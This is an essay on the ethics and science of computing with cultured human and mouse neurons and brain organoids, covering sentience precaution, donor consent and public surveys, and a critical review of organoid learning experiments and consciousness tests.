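If only expected harm matters, even a tiny chance that a neuron culture is conscious becomes alarming when there are enough cultures. A critic could apply the same argument to laptops, yeast or thermostats, and almost any activity would have to stop.

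Much like the sceptics, Birch avoids this problem by requiring positive evidence. He calls being unable to rule out sentience "too low a bar", so thermostats would not become candidates, however many there were. The one-in-a-million row in the table would probably not prompt precautions either, unless the figure was based on some evidence about the tissue.

This solution ignores some risks altogether. A very small chance of harm to billions of cultures might matter more than a realistic chance of harm to ten. Birch's second category partly makes up for this, because a system can still be a priority for research when there is too little evidence about it.

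### Where to draw the line

Starting protection at 12 weeks, at 20 weeks or once there is a working brainstem can seem arbitrary. Birch agrees that a fixed number would be arbitrary as a general test of acceptable risk. He also rejects a British government scale on which "realistic possibility" applies only to outcomes with a probability of at least 40%. But he gives no figure of his own, so two careful people could disagree about whether an organoid is a sentience candidate.

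He accepts that the judgement depends partly on values. Using a brainstem as the threshold at least has a scientific rationale, which a round number lacks, because people lose consciousness when their brainstem stops working. The rationale is weaker for tissue that never belonged to a person, since a new kind of system might not need the same parts. Sceptics offer no more precise threshold. *Neural Organoids*, which sets its threshold at a "non-trivial" likelihood, also presents its approach as proportionate precaution, so the dispute is partly about how much evidence should trigger action.

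### What medicine could lose

Precaution can also harm people if it delays a treatment. The main published critique of the precautionary approach is Żuradzki's *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (2020). Kataoka and colleagues cite him for the point that wrongly attributing consciousness to organoids could restrict research and harm people's welfare in the long run. Such restrictions could affect research on infections as well as on dementia and autism. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova describe organoids that let researchers study how the Zika virus affects the human brain.

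Birch and Browning reply that people could say the same about animal research, which most societies regulate anyway. Regulation lets a scientist argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Its main purpose, in their view, is to stop researchers from using potentially sentient organoids when a simpler model would do.

This is a good answer to the fear of a general ban, but review still takes time and money. That burden is easier to justify for tissue that meets a criterion like the brainstem rule than for every dish of neurons. It is also easier to justify when the tissue is used to pick moves in a game, because delaying that work doesn't harm patients. The founders of organoid intelligence accept some responsibility for precaution. Hartung and colleagues describe the field's founding statement, the Baltimore Declaration, as calling for safeguards against "emergent consciousness" as organoids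 become more sophisticated.

### What a laboratory would do differently

A laboratory would begin by classifying its tissue. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A flat culture with no brainstem, used as a reservoir, would probably be neither. An assembloid with several brain regions, trained for months in a closed loop, would be more likely to qualify as an investigation priority. The laboratory would repeat the classification whenever it added a new type of tissue or form of control.

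If the tissue were a candidate for sentience, Birch would require an ethical review modelled on the one for animal experiments. In Britain, scientists whose work may cause animals to suffer need a licence, and a board must weigh the harm against the benefit. Birch would like the same boards to review research on both animals and organoids, so that they can compare the two. Researchers would have to explain why they could not answer their question with simpler tissue.

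Animal research also follows the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement. Replacement could mean using a reservoir where a closed loop is unnecessary, or leaving out brainstem-like tissue. Reduction means using fewer cultures. While the uncertainty lasts, Milford and colleagues would also limit the number and types of neurons, the uses of the system and the length of experiments. The limit on neuron numbers is easy to enforce, but if Birch is right about brain size, it restricts the wrong feature.

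Refinement, which means causing less suffering, is the hardest to apply because nobody can measure an organoid's welfare. In the DishBrain experiment, silence after a miss might seem kinder than unpredictable stimulation, but it trained the cultures less well. A regular pattern of pulses might be gentler if unpredictability feels bad, but not if the strength of the stimulation does. Until researchers know more, a cautious laboratory could use the weakest and shortest feedback that still produces learning, and record how much each culture receives.

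Birch proposes licences for AI companies that depend on signing a code of good practice, including norms of transparency. He would require this even of companies whose work creates only a small risk of artificial sentience. A similar scheme would suit firms that rent out living neurons, because their customers design the stimulation remotely and may never see the tissue. The firm could use its own software to limit the strength and duration of pulses in every remote experiment.

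## Moral objections that do not depend on consciousness

Around 2000, the British public learned that hospitals in Bristol and at Alder Hey in Liverpool had kept organs from dead children without their families' consent. The public was outraged, even though the organs could not feel anything. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* uses the scandals to argue that people should take organoids seriously as "human things", objects that are also alive and human.

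Someone could likewise be certain that a dish of human neurons feels nothing and still object to putting it in a computer. They might think that human neural tissue deserves respect in itself, or that using it wrongs other people, such as the donor. The hospital scandals mainly support the second objection, because the hospitals had wronged the families.

### An instrumental attitude to what is human

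Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, compare growing organoids with artificial womb technology, which would carry a pregnancy entirely outside the body. They think this technology could be troubling even if scientists used it only for research and no child was ever born, because it would turn gestation into a mechanical procedure and encourage people to treat a fetus as a product.

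They see the same danger in organoids. A laboratory creates an organoid, whose moral status is uncertain, and uses it for other people's purposes. The organoid consists of human neurons and imitates the brain, the organ that people most often link with being human. Treating it as a mere instrument could encourage a "manipulatory" attitude, which might spread to embryos and fetuses and weaken the values that protect human life.

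This argument works even if the tissue feels nothing, because the harm lies in how people come to treat others. But it needs evidence that using the tissue changes people's attitudes, and Lavazza and Reichlin offer none. Laboratories have grown human cells on a large scale since 1951, when doctors took tumour cells from Henrietta Lacks without her consent, and the rules protecting research participants have since become stricter. Neural tissue might affect people differently, but that remains to be shown.

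Lavazza and Reichlin concede that making a computer or other device work better by adding human cells grown in a laboratory is not wrong in itself, and they think appeals to dignity are easy to overcome. Engineers could, for example, alter the cells' DNA so that it matched nobody who had ever lived. This might reassure a donor, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to any use of human neurons, because the altered cells would still be human.

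They think the strongest argument is that many users would be morally uneasy about a device that runs partly on a donor's cells. They compare this with lab-grown human meat, which might harm nobody, but if most people find it disturbing, there is no urgent need to make them accept it. They admit the unease might fade as people get used to the idea. This unease is a good reason to tell users what is in the machine, but a weak reason to stop a willing researcher from renting one.

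### Human origin and potential

A simple argument from human origin goes like this:

1. Every human being has moral status because he or she belongs to the human species.
2. A culture of human neurons is human.
3. So the culture has moral status.

The word "human" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first it means a whole member of the species, and in the second it means made of human cells, which is also true of a blood sample. Human DNA cannot make neurons morally different from skin cells, because neurons grown from a donor's skin have the same genome as the skin. Lavazza and Reichlin see no moral concern in growing skin cells.

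One objection that does not depend on consciousness appeals to potential. In *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp (2025) explain that opponents of embryo research often appeal to what an embryo will become if nothing interrupts it. An organoid has nothing like this potential, and mature neurons on a chip do not divide. Someone might reply that the original stem cells had potential, since scientists may one day turn such cells into eggs or sperm. But then a skin cell that scientists could reprogram would have potential too, and people do not regard the death of a skin cell as a moral loss.

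The same difference weakens the Kantian objection that people should never treat a potential person merely as a means. The neurons in a biological computer can't become a person. If they could, the objection would be powerful, because they exist only to be used.

The source of the cells may still matter. Some organoids come from embryonic stem cells, which laboratories obtain from embryos donated after fertility treatment. A person who thinks those embryos had full moral status could object to a computer made from the cells, even if the neurons have none. Reprogrammed adult cells avoid this problem. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that people who oppose embryo research for this reason should favour carefully limited work on organoids as an alternative.

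Many philosophers base moral status on capacities, such as the ability to feel or to have preferences, rather than on species. Some participants at the Asilomar Conference argued that, for animals with transplanted human neurons, capacities matter more than origins. By that standard, human and mouse cultures with the same capacities deserve the same treatment. The species view is attractive because it protects newborn babies and people with severe brain damage equally, whatever they can do. Its supporters can limit that protection to human individuals, which would exclude cultured tissue.

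### What donors agree to

Objections on behalf of donors can apply even if the tissue has no moral status. Biobanks, which store cells for research, often ask donors for broad consent. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* defines this as consent to an unspecified range of future uses, under certain restrictions. Biobanks use it because a cell line can last for decades and nobody can predict every experiment it will be used in.

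American rules require even less. Once a laboratory removes the details that identify a donor, most later work on the cells no longer counts as research on a human subject (Cohn, Doerr and colleagues, 2025, *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*). Scientists then don't have to tell the donor anything. They can also use leftover samples from medical care without asking the patient, if nobody can identify the patient from the remaining information.

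Hank Greely, the Stanford law professor, argues that broad consent is inappropriate for "controversial uses" that some donors would probably object to. Computing is a likely example. The Asilomar report lists several reasons donors might refuse it, including religious or moral objections to "artificial life" or human-machine hybrids, and concern for the dignity of neural tissue. Some might also fear that an organoid could keep their memories. This is scientifically implausible, but the report raises the question of how a consent process should address the fear.

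A donor could also object for the more ordinary reason that her cells were used for something she hadn't agreed to. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* points out that many donors are patients who may hope to benefit from the research. A woman with epilepsy might give cells to help find a treatment and feel misled if a company used them to play the video game Doom.

The Asilomar participants did not agree on the best form of consent. Very specific consent could burden donors and delay research, while very general consent might not respect donors' choices. The participants did agree that consent practices need continuing attention, particularly for uses like biocomputing that donors might never have imagined.

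Cohn's group brought together 11 scholars, who met six times in 2024 and counted a proposal as agreed if at least nine supported it. They agreed that consent forms should describe brain organoids, when and how laboratories will share the cells, and how sharing affects a donor's ability to withdraw. They did not agree on whether forms should routinely include boxes for refusing particular uses. Some feared that restrictions would make cells less useful and be hard to enforce. A separate panel of seven people, all research participants or caregivers of affected children, unanimously wanted the boxes.

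Both groups opposed asking every past donor for new consent because it would delay important research. The scholars also insisted that any restriction accompany the cell line when laboratories share it, because otherwise the next laboratory would not know which uses the donor had refused.

Two other models are meant to avoid a single, permanent decision. Under dynamic consent, which Hartung and colleagues suggest, donors use an online platform to change their permissions as new uses appear. Under consent for governance, donors approve the rules and the body that will judge future projects. In *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues favour combining approval of the governance rules with short, plain updates at important points.

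### What surveys of donors and the public found

Whether a use is controversial in Greely's sense depends on what potential donors think, so surveys are directly relevant to consent. They are much weaker evidence about whether the tissue itself deserves respect.

*Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025) reports a survey of 326 people, conducted through a crowdsourcing site in December 2022. Nine in ten had never heard of brain organoids, so the researchers explained them before asking about donating cells. They asked first with the usual explanation of the research and later under broad consent.

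| | Willing | It depends | Not willing | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the research explained beforehand | 12% | 64% | 24% | Not offered |
| Under broad consent | 15% | 37% | 36% | 13% |

Willingness to donate depended heavily on the purpose. Between 61% and 70% would donate for each of the medical purposes, but only 42% would for basic research on the brain. Computing was not among the options, but support might well be lower still for a commercial computer, given how far it fell when the medical benefit was less direct.

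Of those who refused broad consent, 74 gave reasons. The most common reason, given by 34, was that they wanted to know what the research was. Many of these people might agree if asked about a particular project. However, the sample was not representative, and 61% of it was male.

People who have already donated seem more willing to give broad consent. Inarimori and colleagues' review of 13 studies includes interviews with 67 American donors and parents of child donors, who generally accepted broad consent for health research but wanted to stay in touch with the researchers. By contrast, *Public perceptions and expectations* reports that only seven of 51 people at workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark chose broad consent without limits. The donors' earlier decision to donate may explain much of the difference. Their answers also concerned medicine, not computing.

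*Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* (Sawai, Koike and Kataoka, 2026) reports that 84% of the same Japanese sample were concerned about commercialisation and 75% about consciousness. Fewer were concerned about violations of human dignity (48%) or scientists "playing God" (28%). More than 90% still supported the research for every purpose listed, all of them scientific or medical.

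Americans are more divided. Cate, Villanueva and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,030 adults in September 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes about human brain organoids* (2026). While 58.7% supported the research, 31.1% said that creating brain organoids was wrong whatever the benefits, and 43.1% said that using them would cross boundaries "that should never be crossed". Among Republicans, 43.1% thought creating them was wrong whatever the benefits, compared with 23.3% of Democrats. The figure was 34% for Catholics and 14% for atheists and agnostics.

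Respondents had read that scientists were trying to link organoids to computers, but only in one sentence after a description of the medical aims. Support for computing alone could therefore be much lower than 58.7%.

Some of this opposition seems independent of consciousness. In another survey of 2,095 Americans, also in Inarimori's review, support depended on people's views of nature, not on how conscious they assumed organoids to be. But in an experiment with 357 people, the possibility of pain or vision did affect moral judgements.

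### Who profits, and whether a donor can withdraw

When a customer rents a neural culture, the company gets the fee and the donor usually gets nothing. The donor may have a stronger legal claim to information than to a share of the profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a leukaemia patient did not own the cells that his doctor had turned into a patented cell line, but let him sue because the doctor had not disclosed his own research and financial interests.

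According to Guo and Zhang's *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* (2026), institutions typically don't pay donors directly, to avoid turning organs into commodities, but may offer benefits such as early access to new treatments. Guo and Zhang want consent forms to state whether donors will receive patent royalties, but note that benefit-sharing guidelines are generally not binding. Early access to treatments would mean little to a donor whose cells ended up in a computer. A company could instead give part of its profits to public health, which Guo and Zhang suggest for research that relies on public resources.

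Potential donors may accept commercial involvement. According to Inarimori's review, the 19 Dutch patients in focus groups for *The ethics and economics of organoid commercialization*, by de Groot, van Daal and colleagues (2025), generally accepted it but worried about excessive profit and losing control.

A donor's ability to withdraw is harder to guarantee than many consent forms suggest. Hartung and colleagues want donors to be able to withdraw as new applications arise. But Cohn and colleagues say that once a laboratory has shared a cell line, a donor can only stop it from being distributed further. *Organoid Ethical Typology* (Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum, 2025) therefore proposes warning donors that giving cells to a biobank may be irreversible.

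A company that rents out computers could do better. Its cultures last only months, so it could stop growing new ones from the donor's cells, destroy its frozen stock and replace the existing cultures as they wear out. This would be much harder if it had sold the cells to customers, and impossible if nobody had kept a record linking the cell line to the donor. Even if it did all this, the company could not undo patents or published results.

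### A ban, a consent rule or disclosure

A ban on computers made from human neurons would need a reason why computing is worse than other uses of those neurons. If human neural tissue is too special to use, the ban would also have to cover medical organoids. A more limited argument is that curing disease can justify using such tissue but playing games cannot. That might support restricting trivial uses, but the same device can serve both purposes. Lavazza and Reichlin themselves ask only for prudence and conditions on approval.

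The case for a consent rule is much stronger. Companies could ask new donors specifically about computing and commercial use, and keep each answer with the cell line. A computer company can use cells from almost any healthy donor, so the usual objection, that such a rule would waste valuable cells, is weak here. It is stronger for researchers studying a rare disease, who may need cells from particular patients. Stem cells keep dividing, so a few willing people could supply thousands of machines. Even if only 15% of people agreed, there would be plenty of donors. For the same reason, a company could replace older cell lines without contacting every past donor.

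At a minimum, these objections support telling customers that a device contains human neurons and what the donor agreed to. But this disclosure does not help a donor who never agreed to have their cells used for computing.

Most of these objections disappear if the neurons come from mice. A mouse cannot consent to research or be misled about it, and mouse tissue raises no question of human dignity. An instrumental attitude to animals might still be a problem, but Lavazza and Reichlin's argument is about protecting what is human. The concern that a culture might feel something would remain, since a mouse culture with the same capacities as a human one would be just as likely to feel. Switching to mice could also do more harm, since it usually means killing animals for each batch of neurons.

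## What neural cultures and organoids have been shown to learn

Much of the argument about moral status depends on what the tissue can do. Kosik is sceptical that cultures learn at all, while Croxford and Bayne would take an organoid more seriously if its activity had adapted to track an environment. DishBrain gave modest evidence of learning within a 20-minute session. Researchers have since given living neurons new tasks and reported better scores, but the software around the tissue can also learn. In the formula y = d(b(e(x))), where b is the living tissue, a higher score is evidence about the neurons only if b changed in a way that helped.

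### Balancing a pole

In 2026 a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz reported in *Cell Reports* that it had trained mouse brain organoids to balance a simulated pole hinged to a cart that slides left and right. Engineers use this task to test control systems. It is like balancing a ruler upright on an open palm, where the hand has to keep moving to stop the ruler falling. The university's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, calls the work the first rigorous academic demonstration of goal-directed learning in brain organoids.

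*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers grew the organoids from mouse embryonic stem cells and put them on dense electrode arrays. They located likely neurons from their spontaneous activity. To map direct connections, they stimulated each neuron 50 times and noted which others fired within 18 milliseconds. They then used the map to choose, by hand, two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two to push the cart, preferring pairs with strong connections.

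An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The organoid made attempts for 15 minutes, which the team calls a cycle, and then usually rested for 45 minutes. It received no training signal while the pole was up. After a failure, the software compared the average balancing time of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, the software could send about 0.3 seconds of pulses to a few other neurons that the team had set aside for training.

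The team compared three conditions. In one, the organoid got none of those pulses. In another, the software stimulated five randomly chosen training neurons. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement learning program chose which pair to stimulate. The program kept a running value for every pair, raising it when balancing times improved after that pair's pulses and lowering it when they got worse. It never moved the cart itself, and Ash Robbins, who led the experiments, compares it to a coach.

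A cycle counted as proficient if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. The researchers based this threshold on the top 1% of results from simulated controllers that pushed the cart at random.

| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

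The announcement reports success rates of 46% with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training. Those figures appear to compare different kinds of session, since in the preprint only the organoids that had adaptive training in every cycle came near 46%. The public dataset also suggests this, as Robbins (2025), in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, counts 432 training cycles, exactly the sum of the four rows above. When the conditions alternated, adaptive training succeeded about five times as often as random training, rather than the ten times implied by the announcement's figures. The difference is still large, and with 21 proficient cycles against three, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

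The cause of the difference is less certain, because the random signal went to five neurons and the adaptive signal to two. Pulses to two neurons might work better regardless of how the software picks them, and a condition with random pairs would have tested this. The preprint also includes no sessions with random signals in every cycle, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 22.8% to 45.4% came from uninterrupted training.

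The tissue did change during training. In one proficient organoid, the early pushes bore little relation to the pole's angle, but by the end of the cycle they followed it along a smooth curve centred near upright. However, training seems to have tuned pathways that already existed. The strength of the direct connections, measured beforehand, accounted for about 45% of the variation in each experiment's best performance. The researchers also chose different input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for ten seconds in its first cycle, so the success rates describe organoids with promising wiring.

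UC Santa Cruz reports that performance fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. The coaching program tracked the value of its pulse pairs over whole experiments, so the longest-lasting memory of the training was probably in the software.

David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks organoids with several brain regions may be needed for lasting improvement. Such organoids would also be more brain-like, which would weaken the sceptics' argument that relies on the tissue's simple structure. Haussler says the aim is to study the brain and treat disease, and that using lab-grown brain tissue in place of ordinary computers "would bring up serious ethical issues", especially if the organoids were human.

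### Finding food by smell

The Santa Cruz team varied the training signal, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the feedback rule fixed in their grid task and varied how information enters the culture. They tested six features of the stimulation: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the current, the width of each pulse, and two timings that set how fast the game runs. Each feature had three or four possible values, giving 1,296 combinations.

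Screening on sixteen cultures, in games of 30 moves, cut the list to 64 combinations. Ten other cultures then played with these, either for 150 moves in a row or for five rounds of 30 moves with two-minute rests. After more than 4,000 hours of play, 12 combinations had produced consistent improvement over the baselines. Fewer than one in a hundred of the original combinations worked, which may help explain why earlier laboratories had such trouble repeating one another's results. A failed training attempt is therefore weak evidence that the tissue cannot learn, because the pulses may have been wrong for it.

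In the long game, cultures with good settings scored 3.6 times as much as a replay of spontaneous neural activity, and in the five short rounds they scored 5.6 times as much. To find out whether the neurons were responsible, Zhou's team measured how often the culture's move matched the smell. Random moves would match it a third of the time.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of configurations | 39% | 53% |
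| Same recordings, left and right swapped | 33% | 41% |
| Same recordings, average of five wrong decodings | 32% | 29% |
| Worst 1% of configurations | 21% | 16% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 9% |

The dish without cells stayed far below chance, so the electronics could not solve the task alone. But this control is easy to beat, because a dish that sends out almost no spikes probably repeats the same move, and an agent stuck against a wall will seldom match the smell.

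In a more informative test, the researchers scrambled the decoding by taking recordings from the best runs and reassigning the chip's three regions to different moves. On average the improvement vanished, so the neurons had come to fire in the right region at the right time, rather than just becoming more active everywhere.

But when only left and right were swapped, about two thirds of the upward trend remained. Zhou and colleagues explain that the cultures mainly learned when to go forward. A rough check on turning is to subtract the swapped score in their figures from the true one, which gives the excess of correct turns over wrong ones as a share of all moves. This excess was six percentage points in the first round, two or three in each of the next three, and 12 in the last, so the cultures learned to tell left from right only at the end, if at all.

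The best runs did not improve steadily either. Their match with the smell went from 39% to 33%, 36% and 39% before jumping to 53%. In the broader group of the best 10% of configurations, it rose only from 35% to 42%. Picking the best runs afterwards guarantees good scores, but it does not explain why the gain came late. Settings chosen with one group of cultures also worked in others, which makes the result more credible. But the team tested settings one after another on the same cultures, with only two minutes between trials, and cannot rule out that earlier stimulation affected later games.

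With the worst settings, cultures started below chance and got worse. The decline differed significantly from the flat results from the dish without cells, and Zhou's team interprets it as real adaptation unrelated to the task. Tiring neurons, or a culture that increasingly repeated one move, could produce a similar decline. Either way, the same kind of tissue with the same feedback rule got better or worse at the game depending on details of the pulses.

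### How narrow the win over software was

The cultures also outscored a deep Q-network, by a factor of 1.18 in the long game and 1.25 in the short rounds. A deep Q-network is a software neural network that learns to predict how much reward each move will bring. The researchers tried around 9,500 versions of it, more than they tried for the cultures, so poor tuning does not explain its lower scores.

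The limits on practice matter more. The cultures and the network each got 150 moves, and the network learned from each move only once. Programs of this type normally store their past moves and learn from them repeatedly, which makes much better use of a short game. They are also designed for long training. With up to 1,000 rounds instead of five, the network reached about 75% of the highest possible score. Zhou and colleagues note that the cultures had not levelled off after five rounds either, but nobody has shown how much more they would improve.

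The task also hardly needs a network. A table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of smell reading and move, can hold everything worth learning, and a simple program could probably fill it in within a few dozen moves. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods on the grounds that these do not capture the complex learning of biological and artificial networks. That is fair for comparing two kinds of network, but it makes the result a poor guide to whether neurons learn faster than the best available software. The result also provides no evidence about large AI models.

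The comparison shows that well-tuned cultures learned more from 150 moves than a small, well-tuned network that saw each move once. This is a respectable result for a dish of neurons, and better evidence of fast learning than anything in the Pong study. Showing that living neurons beat AI would require a much harder task and a comparison with a stronger AI system.

### Doom

In 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots monsters. According to Scientific American, the character explored, met enemies and fired at them, though clumsily, and often died. The project came out of a hackathon with Stanford University, where Sean Cole, an independent researcher, paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm.

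This makes the Doom player a hybrid system. In the reported comparison, the hybrid did better than the algorithm alone, which Scientific American takes as a sign that the neurons contributed to the learning. The magazine gives no scores.

The neurons could improve the result without learning anything. The algorithm might have learned to interpret their activity, as in reservoir computing, or the neurons might have added useful noise, because learning programs often do better when something makes them try unusual moves. Brett Kagan calls the behaviour "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning", but a comparison with the algorithm alone cannot distinguish learning by the neurons from these other explanations.

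Two further tests could help show whether the neurons learned. One would feed the algorithm spikes recorded in an earlier session, which resemble live activity but have no connection to the current game. If the hybrid did just as well, the neurons were only supplying variety. The other would freeze the algorithm halfway through training, so that any further improvement would have to come from the tissue. Until someone reports results like these, the Doom experiment shows that neurons can take part in a complicated game but is only weak evidence that they learned to play it.

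### Reservoirs, where the readout learns

Reservoir systems avoid this ambiguity because a program outside the dish does the training. The best known is Brainoware, which Guo's group introduced in 2023. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) report in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* that features of speech sounds determined which electrodes stimulated the organoid and how strongly, and software identified Japanese vowels from the response. Brainoware also worked on chaotic number sequences, which look random but follow a rule.

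Liu and colleagues say that Brainoware's organoids improved steadily at these tasks. Robbins and colleagues call the process unsupervised, meaning the tissue received no signal about which answers were right. Repeated input may well have changed the organoids' responses and made them easier to interpret, but only the readout learned which response went with which vowel.

The Braille experiment shows how much a readout can do. At the University of Bristol, Liu and colleagues slid a touch sensor on a robot arm across 3D-printed Braille letters. They made ten passes at each of five depths for all 26 letters, which gave 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions and turned each region into a train of pulses whose number, strength, width and delay depended on how the touch had unfolded there. FinalSpark's platform then delivered the pulses to human organoids half a millimetre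 across. The team used a standard classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict the letter from the spikes on each electrode over the next half second.

The classifier was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three together, where guessing would give about 4%. But when the team gave the same classifier the stimulation pattern directly, without the tissue, it scored 82%. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information, and three together roughly preserved it.

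There is a mathematical reason not to expect more. The letter L determines the stimulation S, apart from variation in the touch, and the stimulation produces the response R. Each step depends on the letter only through the step before, so

I(L; R) ≤ I(L; S)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing a signal through tissue cannot add information about the letter. It can only rearrange the information into a form that a simple program finds easier to use, and this is what reservoir computing hopes for.

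Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids were still useful because they made the system more robust. When the team corrupted half of the channels, the accuracy of direct decoding fell to between 55% and 67%, depending on the type of noise, while accuracy with the three organoids stayed between 68% and 83%. However, the team added the corruption after the organoids had responded, so the tissue did not clean up a noisy signal. Each of the three organoids had produced its own version of every letter, so the classifier could use whatever survived. A fairer comparison would give direct decoding three copies of the stimulation pattern, each with separate noise.

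The organoids received no feedback, and their activity did not affect their later input from the sensor. Liu and colleagues say the experiment did not directly test learning or long-term plasticity.

### Building blocks of memory

In the 2025 study *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues in Lena Smirnova's group at Johns Hopkins looked for the mechanisms that learning needs. They did not give the organoids a task.

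That machinery includes genes that neurons switch on soon after they are active. Two hours after the researchers added a drug that makes neurons fire more, at least two of these genes were significantly more active. In its 2023 plan, the group had called for such a response to informative input in 10–30% of an organoid's neurons. The result shows that the genes respond, but not that the organoid passes the planned test, because a drug carries no information and the measurement averaged over all the cells.

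The researchers then tried to change the connections between neurons with electricity. They aimed 32 electrodes at a single neuron and delivered bursts in a rhythm that neuroscientists use to strengthen connections. They did this four times, 13 minutes apart, in ten dishes that each held several organoids. Seven dishes responded more strongly than a dish in which drugs had blocked the receptors that excitatory signals rely on, and their networks became more connected right after each stimulation. The other three had shown little activity from the start.

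An hour or more later, the network as a whole showed no consistent change, but some individual neurons did. Of roughly 750 neurons in the seven dishes, 16 fired more and more over three hours and 35 fired less and less, about 7% altogether. In a recording without stimulation, one in 40 neurons changed this way, which Alam El Din and colleagues treat as the background rate.

Forty neurons are too few to estimate that rate precisely. If 7% of neurons drifted without stimulation, a sample of 40 would contain at most one that drifted about a fifth of the time. The lasting changes may be real, but confirming them requires a larger control group. Firing rates are also an indirect measure of memory, because a neuron can fire more for many reasons besides a stronger connection.

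The title's phrase "building blocks" is fair, since human organoids have working receptors, genes that respond to activity, and connections that change for a short time. Nobody has yet shown that these parts combine to store something useful. The Johns Hopkins tissue may have kept a change for three hours, but it did not learn a task. The Santa Cruz tissue learned a task but lost the ability within 45 minutes.

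### Fifteen linked units

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a network of 15 CL1 units. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked units divided tasks among themselves and that performance and resilience in learning tasks improved.

A group can be more accurate than its members even if none of them learns anything. Suppose 15 units each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, and losing one unit barely changes the result. The Braille study found a similar benefit from using three organoids that had no contact with one another.

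To show that the network itself adds something, the 15 linked units would have to outperform 15 separate units whose answers are pooled by a program. It would also matter how the units are linked. If ordinary software distributes the work and collects the results, the "hive mind" is closer to a group of separate workers. Only units that exchange signals that change how they respond would suggest a larger living system, which may matter for its moral status.

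### Which part learned, and for how long

| What changed | Results | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The readout learned | Braille; Brainoware, perhaps with some change in the tissue | As long as someone keeps the software |
| The tissue adapted to a task | Pong, pole balancing, grid navigation | Minutes; lost after a 45-minute rest in pole balancing, and by the next day in Pong |
| The tissue changed without a task | Johns Hopkins | Up to three hours, in a few neurons |
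| The tissue kept what it had learned | None of these studies | – |
| Not yet clear | Doom, HIVE | – |

To fill the empty row, researchers could train a culture, leave it alone for a day and then test it without feedback. A second culture should get the same pulses at times unrelated to its play. If the first culture still played well and the second did not, the first would have kept a skill and not just the after-effects of stimulation.

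Only the closed-loop results bear on agency, which in a minimal sense means acting to bring about an outcome and changing course when the action fails. The cultures in Pong and the grid task acted, and their behaviour changed with the consequences, while the Braille organoids never acted on anything. Zhou and colleagues describe such cultures as "third-order" systems, because their own past activity shapes how they process the next input. Kagan and others have proposed a ranking of this kind as a necessary condition for detecting agency. Such a ranking would not be sufficient, since the gel that improved at Pong also responded differently because of its history.

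A harder test would be to have the software swap left and right after a culture has learned the grid task, while keeping the feedback running. A culture that adjusts its behaviour to reach the food should recover, while one that had settled into a pattern that happened to work would keep failing. The scrambled decoding in Zhou's study cannot show this, because it rescored old recordings and the neurons could not respond to the change.

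In the pole-balancing task, a coaching program detected when the organoid's performance was slipping and selected the correction. Without the program, the organoid rarely improved enough to pass, so if anything in that set-up pursued a goal, it was the organoid and the program together.

None of these results is direct evidence of feeling. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the pole-balancing study, said the organoids could learn without dopamine, sensory experience or a body to sustain. If he is right, tissue can learn without several things that sceptics think feeling requires, which makes learning weaker evidence of feeling. Forgetting is not evidence against feeling, since people with severe amnesia still feel pain.

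The Johns Hopkins study is slightly more informative about feeling than the training experiments, because it describes what the tissue contains. Its organoids include neurons that make dopamine, and some of their active genes are typical of the midbrain, but having these genes active is far from having the working brainstem that Birch's rule requires.

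## Whether a test could detect feeling in neural tissue

Some patients with severe brain damage are conscious but cannot speak or move to show it. Neuroscientists have developed tests for them that use only brain activity, and some want to try these tests on organoids. Others look to research on animals, which cannot describe their feelings either. All of these tests rely on something that accompanies consciousness in people or animals but may not accompany it in tissue grown in a dish.

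### The echo of a pulse

The best-validated candidate is the perturbational complexity index, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). A magnetic coil held against the head makes a patch of cortex fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. In a waking brain, activity spreads to distant regions and continues for about 300 milliseconds, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*. In deep sleep, the initial response is stronger but stays local and soon fades. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* attributes this to neurons falling silent just after they respond, which stops regions from influencing one another even though the connections between them are intact.

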